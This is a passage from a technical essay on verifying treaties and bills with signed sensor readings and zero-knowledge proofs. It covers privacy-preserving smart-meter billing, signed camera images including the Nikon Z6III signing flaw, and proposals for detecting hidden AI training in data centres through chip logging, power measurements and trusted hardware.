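*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) shows how much such an audit can find. SP1 Hypercube can prove that a standard type of processor ran any given program correctly. Two states could use a system like this to write their agreed program in ordinary code instead of writing the equations by hand. In October 2025, its developers announced that they and Nethermind had verified the equations for 62 processor instructions, but Gunton counted complete and correct proofs for only 51. Because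 of a copying error, one theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing. Other theorems compared an instruction with the specification for a different one, and some proofs were missing or unfinished.

Separate tests had found a bug in a jump instruction that made the system fail on some valid programs. The bug would prevent a host from proving a lawful result, but it would not help a host cheat. The developers have since fixed it.

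None of these projects connects a soundness proof for the whole protocol to both the code of a checker in use and the equations of the program it checks. Formal verification has made the trusted parts smaller and easier to list, but Gunton's list still includes Lean's core, the specifications, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the wording and assumptions of the theorems.

### The alternative of a trusted processor

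The parties could give the readings to a sealed processor that runs the agreed program and signs the answer, instead of asking the host for a proof. An information barrier for warheads works in much this way. In 1989, Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a protocol that would be secure if "an angel or someone B trusted" confirmed a claim, and they wanted a zero-knowledge proof to be able to replace such a trusted party.

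A trusted processor needs much less computation than a proof, because it performs the analysis only once and at normal speed. But it brings back the problem of the information barrier, a complicated device that both sides have to trust. With a proof, the verifying party relies on its own checker and can compare the result with that of a second checker from another supplier. Both sides still depend on the sensor and its key, as they would with a trusted processor.

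The parties gain more from moving the analysis out of the trusted device when the analysis is complicated. A warhead detector could in principle sign a commitment to its counts, and the host could prove that the counts match the secret template closely enough. But Kütt and Glaser's inspection program is already very short, and the detector would need new code for hashing and signing, so the trusted device might not become any simpler. The parties would gain much more if the analysis moved out of the device were a neural network that classifies a data centre's work.

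## Signed meter readings and camera images with proofs by the user, 2010 to 2025

Around 2010, electricity suppliers in many countries began to install smart meters, which record a household's consumption every 15 or 30 minutes. Suppliers wanted the readings so they could charge more at busy times. But the readings also show when people are at home, when they sleep and which appliances they use. In the 2014 talk *Engineering privacy-friendly computations*, Danezis recalls that German police in the 1970s used records of low electricity consumption to find a hideout of the Red Army Faction. In the Netherlands, a public outcry halted the rollout of smart meters.

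The supplier, as the verifying party, needs a correct bill from a customer who would gain by understating it, and the customer wants the supplier to learn only the total. Cryptographers worked out a complete design for this case, similar to arrangement (b), that uses signed commitments and a proof by the host.

### A bill that the customer computes

*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2011) divides the work among the meter, the supplier and any device the customer chooses, such as a phone or a web browser.

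The supplier signs its tariff and sends it to the customer. During the month, the meter numbers each reading, commits to the reading and the time of day, and signs the commitments together with the reading's number. It gives the customer the readings, the signatures and the random numbers that open the commitments. At the end of the month, the customer's device looks up the price for each reading, adds up the bill and proves that it did so correctly. The supplier receives the bill, the proof and the signed commitments, but no readings. It checks the signatures and the proof, and makes sure that no reading's number is missing.

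Without the numbering, a customer could leave out the most expensive evening of the month. The supplier also has to know how many readings to expect, which is easy for a meter that takes one every half hour. Rial and Danezis suggest that a device that reports irregularly sign the total number of readings at the end of each billing period.

### The arithmetic of one bill

Suppose the meter records 2, 5 and 1 units in three periods, priced at 10, 30 and 10 pence per unit. The bill is 2 × 10 + 5 × 30 + 1 × 10 = 180 pence.

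The commitments in this scheme are not hashes. The parties agree on a large prime number *p* and two other numbers, *g* and *h*. To commit to a reading *r*, the meter picks a random number *o*, called the opening, and computes

*C* = *g*^*r* · *h*^*o*,

keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Like a hash with a random number mixed in, *C* hides the reading. But it also allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their readings, and raising a commitment to the tenth power gives a commitment to ten times its reading. The openings add and multiply in the same way.

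If the three openings are 3, 1 and 4, the meter signs *C*₁ = *g*²*h*³, *C*₂ = *g*⁵*h*¹ and *C*₃ = *g*¹*h*⁴. The customer's device applies the prices to the openings too, which gives 3 × 10 + 1 × 30 + 4 × 10 = 100. It sends the supplier the bill, 180, and the number 100. The supplier raises each commitment to the power of its price and checks that

*C*₁¹⁰ · *C*₂³⁰ · *C*₃¹⁰ = *g*¹⁸⁰ · *h*¹⁰⁰.

A correct bill always passes, because the exponents of *g* on the left add up to 20 + 150 + 10 = 180 and those of *h* to 30 + 30 + 40 = 100. With *p* = 107, *g* = 4 and *h* = 25, for example, the commitments are 48, 27 and 86, and both sides of the equation equal 42.

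Suppose the customer claims that the bill is 170. With the same 100, the right side comes to 25 instead of 42, and the supplier rejects the bill. The customer could look for another opening that makes 170 fit, which is easy with such a small prime. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that 10 works, because 4¹⁷⁰ · 25¹⁰ also leaves 42. In general, the customer needs a number *o*′ for which *h*^(*o*′ − 100) = *g*¹⁰. Finding one is the discrete logarithm problem, which no practical method can solve on today's computers when the prime is hundreds of digits long.

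If the customer substitutes a lower reading, the commitment changes and the meter's signature no longer matches. Using a false price also fails, because the supplier runs the check with its own prices. The customer also signs the bill, so the supplier can't later claim that it was higher.

### When the price itself must stay hidden

This check works only if the supplier knows which price applied to each reading. Some tariffs charge more per unit as consumption rises, for example 2 for each of the first three units, 5 for each of the next four and 8 for each unit after that. A reading of 9 then costs 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 8 = 42. A supplier that saw the top rate applied would know that the reading was above 7.

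For such tariffs, the supplier signs each line of the price list separately. The customer then proves in zero knowledge that they hold a signed line whose range includes the hidden reading, and that they calculated the price from that line. This takes far more computation. The table shows Rial and Danezis's results for 1,000 readings (about three weeks' worth) on one processor core with 2,048-bit numbers.

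| | Price depends only on the time | Price depends on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's device produces the proof | 4 milliseconds | 41 seconds |
| Supplier checks it | 35 milliseconds | 89 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 250 kilobytes | 10.6 megabytes |

A single processor core could check three weeks of bills for 27 million British households in about 12 days if prices depended only on the time. A laptop-class processor needed 0.19 seconds to prove a week's bill in a web browser.

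The meter does much less computation. It computes one commitment per reading, which takes two exponentiations, and one signature per billing period. Rial and Danezis did not measure this but judged that a cheap smart card could easily do it. Danezis later wrote that even 8-bit microcontrollers could do it in the time allowed.

The meter does not have to transmit the commitments either. It derives the openings from a secret key that it shares with the customer, whose device can then recompute the commitments from the readings. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering*, a guide for meter manufacturers, therefore counts only one extra 256-byte signature per batch. This adds 2.2% to the data if the meter signs monthly and 66.7% if it signs daily.

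### A meter that the customer does not trust

Suppliers usually provide the meters, so the customer is in the same position as a state hosting a foreign seismometer. A supplier that had fixed the meter's random numbers in advance could work out every reading from its commitment. Rial and Danezis acknowledge that their basic scheme does not protect against this.

They offer a variant in which the meter only signs the plain readings, and the customer's device makes the commitments with its own random numbers. The device then proves in zero knowledge that each commitment contains a reading with a valid signature from the meter. The supplier never sees the signatures, so the meter cannot use them to send hidden bits, as Simmons had feared a seismic station might. The proof is longer because it has to cover every signature.

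In *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited*, Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss (2016) also use meters that only measure and sign. Their version covers customers with several meters, such as a tenant with one in the flat and another in a shared laundry room. The supplier learns the combined bill but not how much each meter contributed.

### A box on the line

*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, by Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, uses the same arithmetic but performs it in a separate component between the meter and the supplier, which could be a router or a program on a home computer. The component intercepts the day's readings, fetches the prices and passes on only the bill, the combined opening and the signed commitments. The supplier does not need to trust the component, because a false bill would fail the check.

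This design needs new software in the meter but no new hardware. In one existing reporting format, the meter sends a table and can sign each column separately. The box can therefore delete the columns with the readings and openings without invalidating the signatures on the others. A household without a box would send the whole table and get its bill as usual, so a supplier could serve both kinds of customer.

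On a laptop processor, committing to a day's 96 readings took 126 milliseconds, and the supplier's check took about 9. Jawurek and colleagues estimate that one computer could check about a million households a day, although their timings would allow nearly ten million. Daily data grows from 384 bytes to about 27 kilobytes, because this version sends every commitment first to the box and then to the supplier, but even a slow mobile connection can carry that much.

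### Bills that give readings away

A bill can reveal a reading even if the customer's proof is valid and reveals nothing else. Danezis gives the example of a tariff that charges 1 per unit in one half-hour and 0 at all other times, so the bill equals the reading for that half-hour. A supplier could also extract several readings at once. With prices of 1, 100 and 10,000, the readings 2, 5 and 1 produce a bill of 10,502, from which anyone can read all three.

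Danezis proposes adding a random positive amount to each bill, so that the customer never underpays. If the amounts come from a suitable distribution, a change in any one reading hardly affects the probability of any particular bill, a guarantee known as differential privacy. To avoid paying extra for this privacy, each customer tallies the overpayments and claims a rebate at the end of a long period, such as a year. Customers who wanted still more privacy could pay into an account and prove only that their payments covered their consumption.

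Adding random noise works better for bills than for treaty limits. A data centre that stayed just below a power limit could fail the check because of the noise, and a rebate at the end of the year would not undo the accusation. For treaty limits, agreeing on the questions beforehand, as with the traffic data, seems more practical. A regulator could review tariffs in the same way.

### From bills to any computation

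Rial and Danezis designed their proofs for particular kinds of tariff. Backes and colleagues designed ADSNARK to let a host prove the result of any program run on signed data. Their model has three parties. A source, such as a meter, signs each measurement along with a label, such as the time. A prover, here the customer, receives the values and runs the program. A checker knows the labels but not the values, and accepts the result only if the program ran on the values that the source signed under those labels. The source does not need to know in advance what anyone will compute.

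The model fits many situations besides metering. A wearable sensor could sign health data from which its owner calculates an insurance premium, or a bookkeeper could sign a company's accounts so that the company can answer an auditor's questions without disclosing the accounts.

Backes and colleagues used a form of authentication that the proof system can process directly, with the same kind of arithmetic it uses for everything else. The obvious alternative is to include the signature check in the program whose execution the host proves. But checking one signature probably takes well over a thousand multiplications, so a month of meter readings would add more than a million multiplications to a program that might otherwise be short.

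For a test program with 50,000 multiplications and 1,000 signed inputs, the time to produce a proof fell from 491 seconds to 20. The proving key, a file that the host has to store, shrank from 319 megabytes to 16. But checking time rose from 0.06 seconds to 0.61, and the proof grew from 0.3 kilobytes to 126. This is a worthwhile tradeoff when proving is the bottleneck.

ADSNARK also has a mode in which the proof is only 0.4 kilobytes, but the checker must hold the source's secret key. The checker could use that key to authenticate false readings, so the proof would not convince outsiders.

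A sensor that signs commitments avoids the problem in another way, because the verifying party checks those signatures outside the proof.

### When the host can choose what the sensor signs

A household can make its meter sign almost any reading by switching appliances on and off. This is harmless for billing, since the household pays for what it uses. But Fiore and Nitulescu (2016) found in *On the (In)security of SNARKs in the Presence of Oracles* that it complicates the security argument for proofs about signed data.

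In their example, Alice asks Bob to sign messages of her choice, and later proves to someone else that she has his signature on a message with a certain property. Suppose Bob never signed such a message. The proof system guarantees that one could extract the message and signature from Alice's program. That signature would be a forgery, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible, so it seems that Alice cannot cheat.

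The flaw is that the guarantee applies to a program running alone on a given input, whereas Alice's program requested signatures from Bob as it ran. One can treat Alice and Bob as a single program, but its input then includes Bob's secret key, and the extraction may depend on that key. Anyone with the key can make Bob's signatures, so extracting one this way would not show that Alice had forged anything.

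Fiore and Nitulescu showed that no general repair is possible. Under a very mild assumption, for any limit on the length of proofs there is an unforgeable signature scheme for which no proof system within that limit can keep the guarantee. They also found the gap in the security argument for the general construction that Backes and colleagues had published. (Fiore was an author of both papers.)

The signature schemes behind the negative result may be highly artificial, and the result does not break a working system. Fiore and Nitulescu also proved that some combinations are safe. If the signer hashes each message before signing it, as most real systems do, and the hash behaves like an ideal random function, any SNARK keeps its guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the host must choose all the data it wants signed before it sees the proof system's public parameters, but that is hard to arrange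 for a meter that runs for years. Designers of a signing sensor should therefore choose the signature scheme and the proof system together, even though each may be secure on its own.

### Why the meters did not spread

These billing systems appear never to have gone beyond prototypes. In 2014 Danezis mainly blamed the cost, including that of changing suppliers' systems and paying cryptographers. The industry was still trying to adopt public-key cryptography, and neither data protection nor consumer protection authorities employed cryptographers who might have pressed for something better.

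According to Danezis's earlier white paper, British energy companies insisted on "utility robustness", meaning that essential processes should not depend on a customer's computer or broadband connection. Microsoft's guide addresses this objection by having the supplier store the readings in encrypted form while the meter keeps the key, which provides a fallback if customers do not compute their bills. But this also weakens the customer's control over the readings.

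A related method did reach a large test bed in the Netherlands, with the meter manufacturer Elster among the participants. It adds up the consumption of a group of households and involves no bills or proofs. Each meter adds to its reading a number derived from shared keys, and these numbers sum to zero across the group. Meters with readings of 2, 5 and 1 might add 7, −3 and −4 and report 9, 2 and −3. The reports still sum to 8, but no single report reveals a household's consumption. If one meter fails, the group's total is lost.

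Electricity suppliers had little reason to pay for a system that would give them less data. Two states negotiating a treaty might have more reason to do so, because the host state might refuse monitoring altogether if it had to hand over its readings.

### Proofs about edited photographs

Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. These cameras sign each picture together with details such as the time and place, so readers can check whether anyone has altered it since.

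Newspapers rarely publish a picture exactly as the camera took it. They crop it, shrink it or blur a face, and any of these changes invalidates the camera's signature. Under the C2PA standard, approved editing software signs the new version, so readers must trust the software and its key as well as the camera. With a zero-knowledge proof, they need to trust only the camera. The newspaper, as the host, proves that it has an original with a valid signature and that an agreed edit, such as cropping, turns that original into the published picture. The proof does not reveal what the newspaper cropped or blurred.

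Naveh and Tromer built the first such system, PhotoProof, in 2016. Datta, Chen and Boneh write in *VerITAS* that it showed the idea could work but was too slow for practical use. Kang and colleagues' *ZK-IMG* (2022) was about a hundred times faster, but the largest image in its tests had 0.9 megapixels, while the signing cameras from Sony and Leica produce images of about 33 megapixels.

Most of the work goes into proving that the host hashed the original correctly, because the signature covers only the hash. A 30-megapixel picture contains about 90 megabytes of data. Datta and colleagues found that their computer could not complete this proof for even one megapixel with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. They therefore had the camera first reduce the picture to 4 kilobytes with a function that uses only simple linear operations, then apply Poseidon to the result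 and sign the 32-byte output.

With this method, proving an edit of a 30-megapixel picture takes just under an hour and costs about $2.42 in rented computing. If the signer is a powerful computer, such as a server that labels AI-generated images, it can prepare a more elaborate commitment before signing. The host can then produce the proof in less than five minutes for about nine cents. In both cases, a reader's browser can check the proof in about two seconds. A small sensor may not have the memory or processing power to prepare the more elaborate commitment.

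A newspaper could afford $2.42 for an important picture, but perhaps not for every picture it prints. It would also need a large computer, because VerITAS uses up to 120 gigabytes of memory, according to *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026), which presents a successor designed to use less. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes signatures that remain valid when someone crops the picture. These require less computation than proofs but do not allow blurring or resizing.

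The same approach can reveal selected facts about a picture that stays secret. *ZK-IMG* gives the example of the photograph showing President Obama and his advisers in the White House Situation Room during the raid on Osama bin Laden. Officials could have published a hash and a proof at the time, then released the picture later to show that it had existed when they published the hash. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a proof that a camera took a picture within a certain distance of a public landmark, without revealing the exact position. An inspector could use such a proof to show that a photograph came from the agreed site.

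### A signed picture of a flying pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let owners of its Z6III camera sign their pictures under the C2PA standard. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got a camera to sign a picture taken with a different camera. Horshack took the picture with a camera that did not sign, then moved the memory card to one that did. The second camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new picture with one already on the card. Horshack left the lens cap on so that the new picture was black and added nothing. The camera signed the combination, and an online checking tool accepted it.

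Horshack later had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the signed picture was an exact digital copy, which Horshack had converted to Nikon's file format, and not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service. Checking tools also continued to accept the pictures, because by default they did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack turned that check on, the pictures failed. *Nikon Image Space is no more* (Nikon Rumors, August 2026) noted that the signing service was still unavailable.

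The signature correctly showed that this camera had signed this file, and nobody had broken the cryptography or stolen a key. But the file could contain anything the camera's software could put there, so everyone who relied on the signature was also relying on the multiple-exposure mode and the code that read old pictures from the card. An editing proof like VerITAS's would not have helped, since Horshack could have cropped the pug picture and produced a valid proof that the result came from a signed original.

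A device that only measures and signs would have no multiple-exposure mode. The camera could sign each picture separately, and a photographer who combined two could prove how they were combined. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (Haider and Rinner, 2018) describes a prototype closer to this idea, in which the image sensor protects its own readings before they reach the software of the surrounding phone or computer. The sensor derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip. The surrounding device, which nobody has to trust, produces the proofs that protect the owner's privacy.

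Revocation also hurt honest users. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of origin, because genuine and fraudulent signatures looked the same. This would be a serious problem under a treaty, because a host that expected its sensor's records to incriminate it might want someone to discover a flaw in the sensor, which would force the verifying party to discard the records. Using several sensor designs, as with the digitisers at the test-ban stations, would reduce the damage.

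Even a camera without such flaws can only record the light that enters its lens. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) demonstrates this with an app that follows the C2PA standard. When used to photograph a deepfake, the app produces a genuine signed photograph of a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. The check cannot rule out a staged scene, and if it runs inside the camera, readers have to trust that analysis too. The camera could instead sign its depth measurements along with the picture, and readers could analyze them with their own software.

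## First designs for AI data centres, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, training the most capable AI models took hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Governments that agreed to restrict such runs would need a way to check each other's data centres. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on code and data that neither companies nor states want to show a rival. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips record very little and doing the analysis elsewhere, much as in arrangement (c).

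### Fingerprints of a model in training

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights in its memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) interrupts the work at random moments, copies this share to the host's own storage and computes a hash of it. The firmware either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifying party trusts. The timing has to be random because a host that could predict it could load harmless weights into the memory just before each copy.

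The host keeps a record of every training run, including the settings, the data in the order used and copies of the weights saved along the way. At first it gives the verifying party only hashes of this record. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the host has to say which run it came from. The host then gives the full record to a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These computers check the record against its hashes and rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training. Each rerun starts from one saved copy of the weights and should approximately reproduce the next. The match isn't exact because the hardware's calculations vary slightly at random. Other programs on these computers can then check whether the run broke a rule about, for example, the amount of computation, the kind of data or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

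Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a host owns 100,000 H100 chips, each of which records a hash of the weights every ten days on average. Weights recorded before a run crosses the limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that continues for another 10²⁵ operations. To do these further operations in 30 days, the host needs about 3,900 chips at full speed. After 30 days, each of them has a 95% chance of holding at least one incriminating hash. A chip picked at random from all 100,000 therefore has about a 3.7% chance of holding one, and inspectors who examine 62 chips have a 90% chance of catching the run. For a world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 checks a year, which would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy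 Agency had in 2021.

The design depends on several things that did not exist, most importantly a reliable test of whether a training record is genuine. A host might forge a record that ends in the right weights, and might be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests that the chip also log a hash of the settings and data before training begins, when the host cannot yet know what weights will result. This doesn't work when a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because that data does not exist before training.

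The firmware also has to find the weights in the chip's memory, but different programs store them in different places. Many of the chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which ones were training a model, so some would have to remain exempt.

Shavit also accepts that a state with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. A chipmaker that colluded with the host could leave a way to turn off the logging. The logging program is small, but it runs on one of the most complicated chips in existence, made by a company the verifying party may not trust.

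### On the chip, on the cable or outside the rack

For their 2025 report, Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to reduce dependence on the AI chip. They divide the technical options into on-chip mechanisms, network taps, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electric power.

| | What it records | Where the analysis happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
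| On-chip mechanisms | Which code and data produced a result | On the AI chip or in a later confidential check | Security features that can resist a state, in chips already in use |
| Network taps | A random sample of the data passing between chips or servers | On separate trusted chips, on site or in a trusted cluster | Suitable taps, and a way to show that the traffic fits only the declared work |
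| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions | On separate trusted chips, on site or in a trusted cluster | Suitable sensors, reliable estimates of the power a job needs, and tests for forged records |

The taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres, and their designers can put security ahead of speed. But a tap on every link between chips would require changes to hardware that is proprietary or packaged together with the chips. Taps farther from the chips can be simpler but miss some of the traffic. Baker and colleagues also point out that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the decryption key. Tap designs from 2026 address some of these problems.

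Analog sensors cannot show what a chip computed, so Baker and colleagues combine them with a version of Shavit's reruns. The host declares all its large jobs, and trusted computers rerun samples of them to check the declarations. The sensor readings then show whether these jobs account for nearly all the chips' activity. The most precise version might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

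Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, though it is unclear how well these would work against a determined state.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect most methods to need years of development. They stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in.

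One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising proposals is to limit the data connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 200 gigabytes, while a word of generated text takes only a few bytes. A slow link could therefore allow a group to answer users' questions but prevent it from efficiently joining a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need a classifier or access to the host's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, but they warn that training methods for widely separated chips are improving, which could weaken the limit.

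### Telling training from other work

Scher and Thiergart thought a chip's work would probably be difficult to classify from signals such as power draw if a state was trying to hide it. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how much such signals reveal.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used performance counters that Nvidia chips already have. Once a second they recorded nine values, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 kinds of work on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier that recognised AI training with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99% on undisguised work. But classifiers trained on a single consumer chip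 often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre chips.

The classifier also mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. In a facility with 10,000 chips and no training, this would produce around 300 false alarms in every half-minute window. A verifying party would have to look for alarms that persisted or that appeared on many chips at once.

A host can also disguise its workload to mislead a classifier. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when the classifier had not seen them before. The designers of these disguises had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

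If a treaty lets both sides inspect the analysis software, the host can use what it learns to design a better disguise. Signed raw data partly solve this problem. If the verifying party holds the readings, it can run a secret detector on its own computer. If it holds only commitments to the readings, it can reveal a new detector after the host has committed to the data and can no longer change them. Shavit makes a similar point about training records and notes that nuclear inspectors do not disclose all their methods either.

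The main weakness of the counters is that the host's software reads them and can report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures on the readings and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. These requirements bring back much of the difficulty with Shavit's firmware.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the chip's power cables. Their recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw falls after the main calculations, when it updates the weights, a step that depends on the speed of its memory. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%. They used only one chip, so it is not known whether the detector would work on others.

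The signal is harder to read farther from the chips. A large training run alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the whole facility's power draw rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data. With at least two readings a second, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It found only 33% at one reading a second, the rate of the meter in the opening example.

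In the same simulations, the best disguise still went undetected after a full day in 13% of runs. A small-scale training experiment suggested that training with this disguise would take 93% more computation to reach the same result. Other regular loads, such as large batches of questions for a finished model, can also set off the detector. Batteries installed to protect the grid from the power swings could hide the rhythm, and the meter would then have to go between the batteries and the chips.

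Researchers have tested network traffic less on its own. Rahman and Tajdari found that training spread over several chips was harder to disguise than training on one, partly because of its communication patterns. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised cases, but it used all the counters together, so the result does not show how well a bandwidth meter would work by itself.

### Looking for anything undeclared

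The classifiers that use performance counters or a probe on the chip's power cables learn from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of one H200 chip while it did only permitted work, such as generating text or sitting idle. The software scores each later five-second window by how much it differs from these recordings. It flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold, which Kimpson set using separate recordings of permitted work.

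This method flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including windows where the training was disguised in one of five ways new to the method. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a single small model, and the simulated host did not adapt to the detector.

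Kimpson also showed how easily the method can go wrong. In one test, the software learned only what text generation looked like, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. Idle time looked so unfamiliar to the software that the threshold rose high enough to let training through. The detector then missed all 188 episodes, but it appeared to be working because it raised no alarms on permitted work. A host could deliberately cause a similar failure by running training while the inspectors made their recordings.

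The inspectors could find the threshold error by testing the detector on known examples of training. The faulty version flagged 0.17% of them, while the correct version flagged them all. The inspectors could then correct the software and rerun it on the old data, provided they had kept the signed readings of the current. If the detector had instead run inside a sealed device that reported only "compliant", months of monitoring might be lost.

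### How much computation does a joule buy?

Many proposed rules limit total computation, and a power meter seems well suited to checking them because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated how closely energy use limits hidden computation. On an Nvidia A100, energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25 across the arithmetic they measured, depending mainly on the number format and, to a lesser extent, on the values being multiplied.

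Suppose the verifying party knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each operation then costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifying party has to allow for the higher figure, so a host that achieves the lower one saves 1.09 picojoules per operation, which it can spend on hidden work. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers may cost only 0.51. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the savings pay for hidden operations equal to

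0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of that capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The hidden work can exceed the chip's nominal capacity because the chip processes 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is an upper bound, and a real host may be unable to make all these savings at once. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a dishonest one that used the same energy, the dishonest one contained hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. They could reduce the upper bound to 5.9% only by making several strong assumptions. One is that the verifying party can rerun the declared work under the same conditions, including the same clock speed, which no method available today can establish from outside the chip.

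A total energy reading is weak evidence of how much computation took place, although the pattern of power draw can be good evidence of what kind it was. A limit set in megawatts avoids the need to estimate computation from energy, but it restricts electricity use rather than computation.

### Less secret and less informative

Coarse readings are easier for a host to accept because finer ones can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari's counters contain no weights, training data or program code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical measurements revealed the structure and weights of a neural network. A probe that takes ten million readings a second might therefore expose trade secrets that a meter at the facility's entrance would not.

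But these coarse readings may show only that a chip was training a model, not whether the model was being trained to translate or to write cyberweapons. Baker and colleagues consider classification a useful supplement but too imprecise for checking rules about particular kinds of development. Checking those rules requires evidence about the model, the data or the code.

Shavit's design provides such evidence but keeps it inside the jointly trusted facility, because cryptographic proofs were too inefficient for the largest training runs. Later work has tried to make these proofs more efficient.

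### The case for a trusted processor

A processor that analyses the data where they arise could avoid both the trusted facility and the delay. Many recent chips offer a version of this, called a trusted execution environment or confidential computing. The host and the verifying party encrypt their data so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can read them, and even the chip's owner cannot see them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that customers could use this to prove specific facts about their work to a cloud company or regulator. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technique to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined.

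A processor of this kind can read the code and data directly, so it does not have to infer what is being run from a power trace. It can also respond to a violation immediately. Baker and colleagues describe chips that will not run forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Shavit's inspectors might discover a violation a month after a run had finished, by which time the host could have copied the model to other computers.

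The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that could disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A separate module would also be easier to examine than the AI chip.

However, secure hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Some products have improved, and iPhones have become much harder to break into. But Baker and colleagues find that makers of fast chips rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their designs, and often sacrifice security for speed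 and early release. Firmware updates can fix only some flaws, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Rival states also need to know that the finished chip matches the design they inspected. Baker and colleagues still list this as an open research problem. The United States might suspect that a chip made in China contains a hidden switch, and China might suspect the same of an American chip. A signature from the chip in question could not settle the matter for either side.

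A lock that can stop forbidden work can do more harm when it fails than a sensor that only signs measurements. A failed sensor deprives the verifying party of evidence, but if a lock fails or a rival gains control of it, the host could lose the use of its data centre. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger, but it would also delay the shutdown, and the lock's appeal was that it could act quickly.

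Analysis on a trusted cluster still requires secure hardware. The cluster may need the same type of chip as the host to reproduce its results, and that chip could contain the same backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the host's code to run on the verifying party's own hardware as a check. Simulating the host's chip in software would avoid the need for the chip, but one expert they interviewed estimated an overhead of about 10,000 times normal operation, which would make simulation practical only for very small samples.

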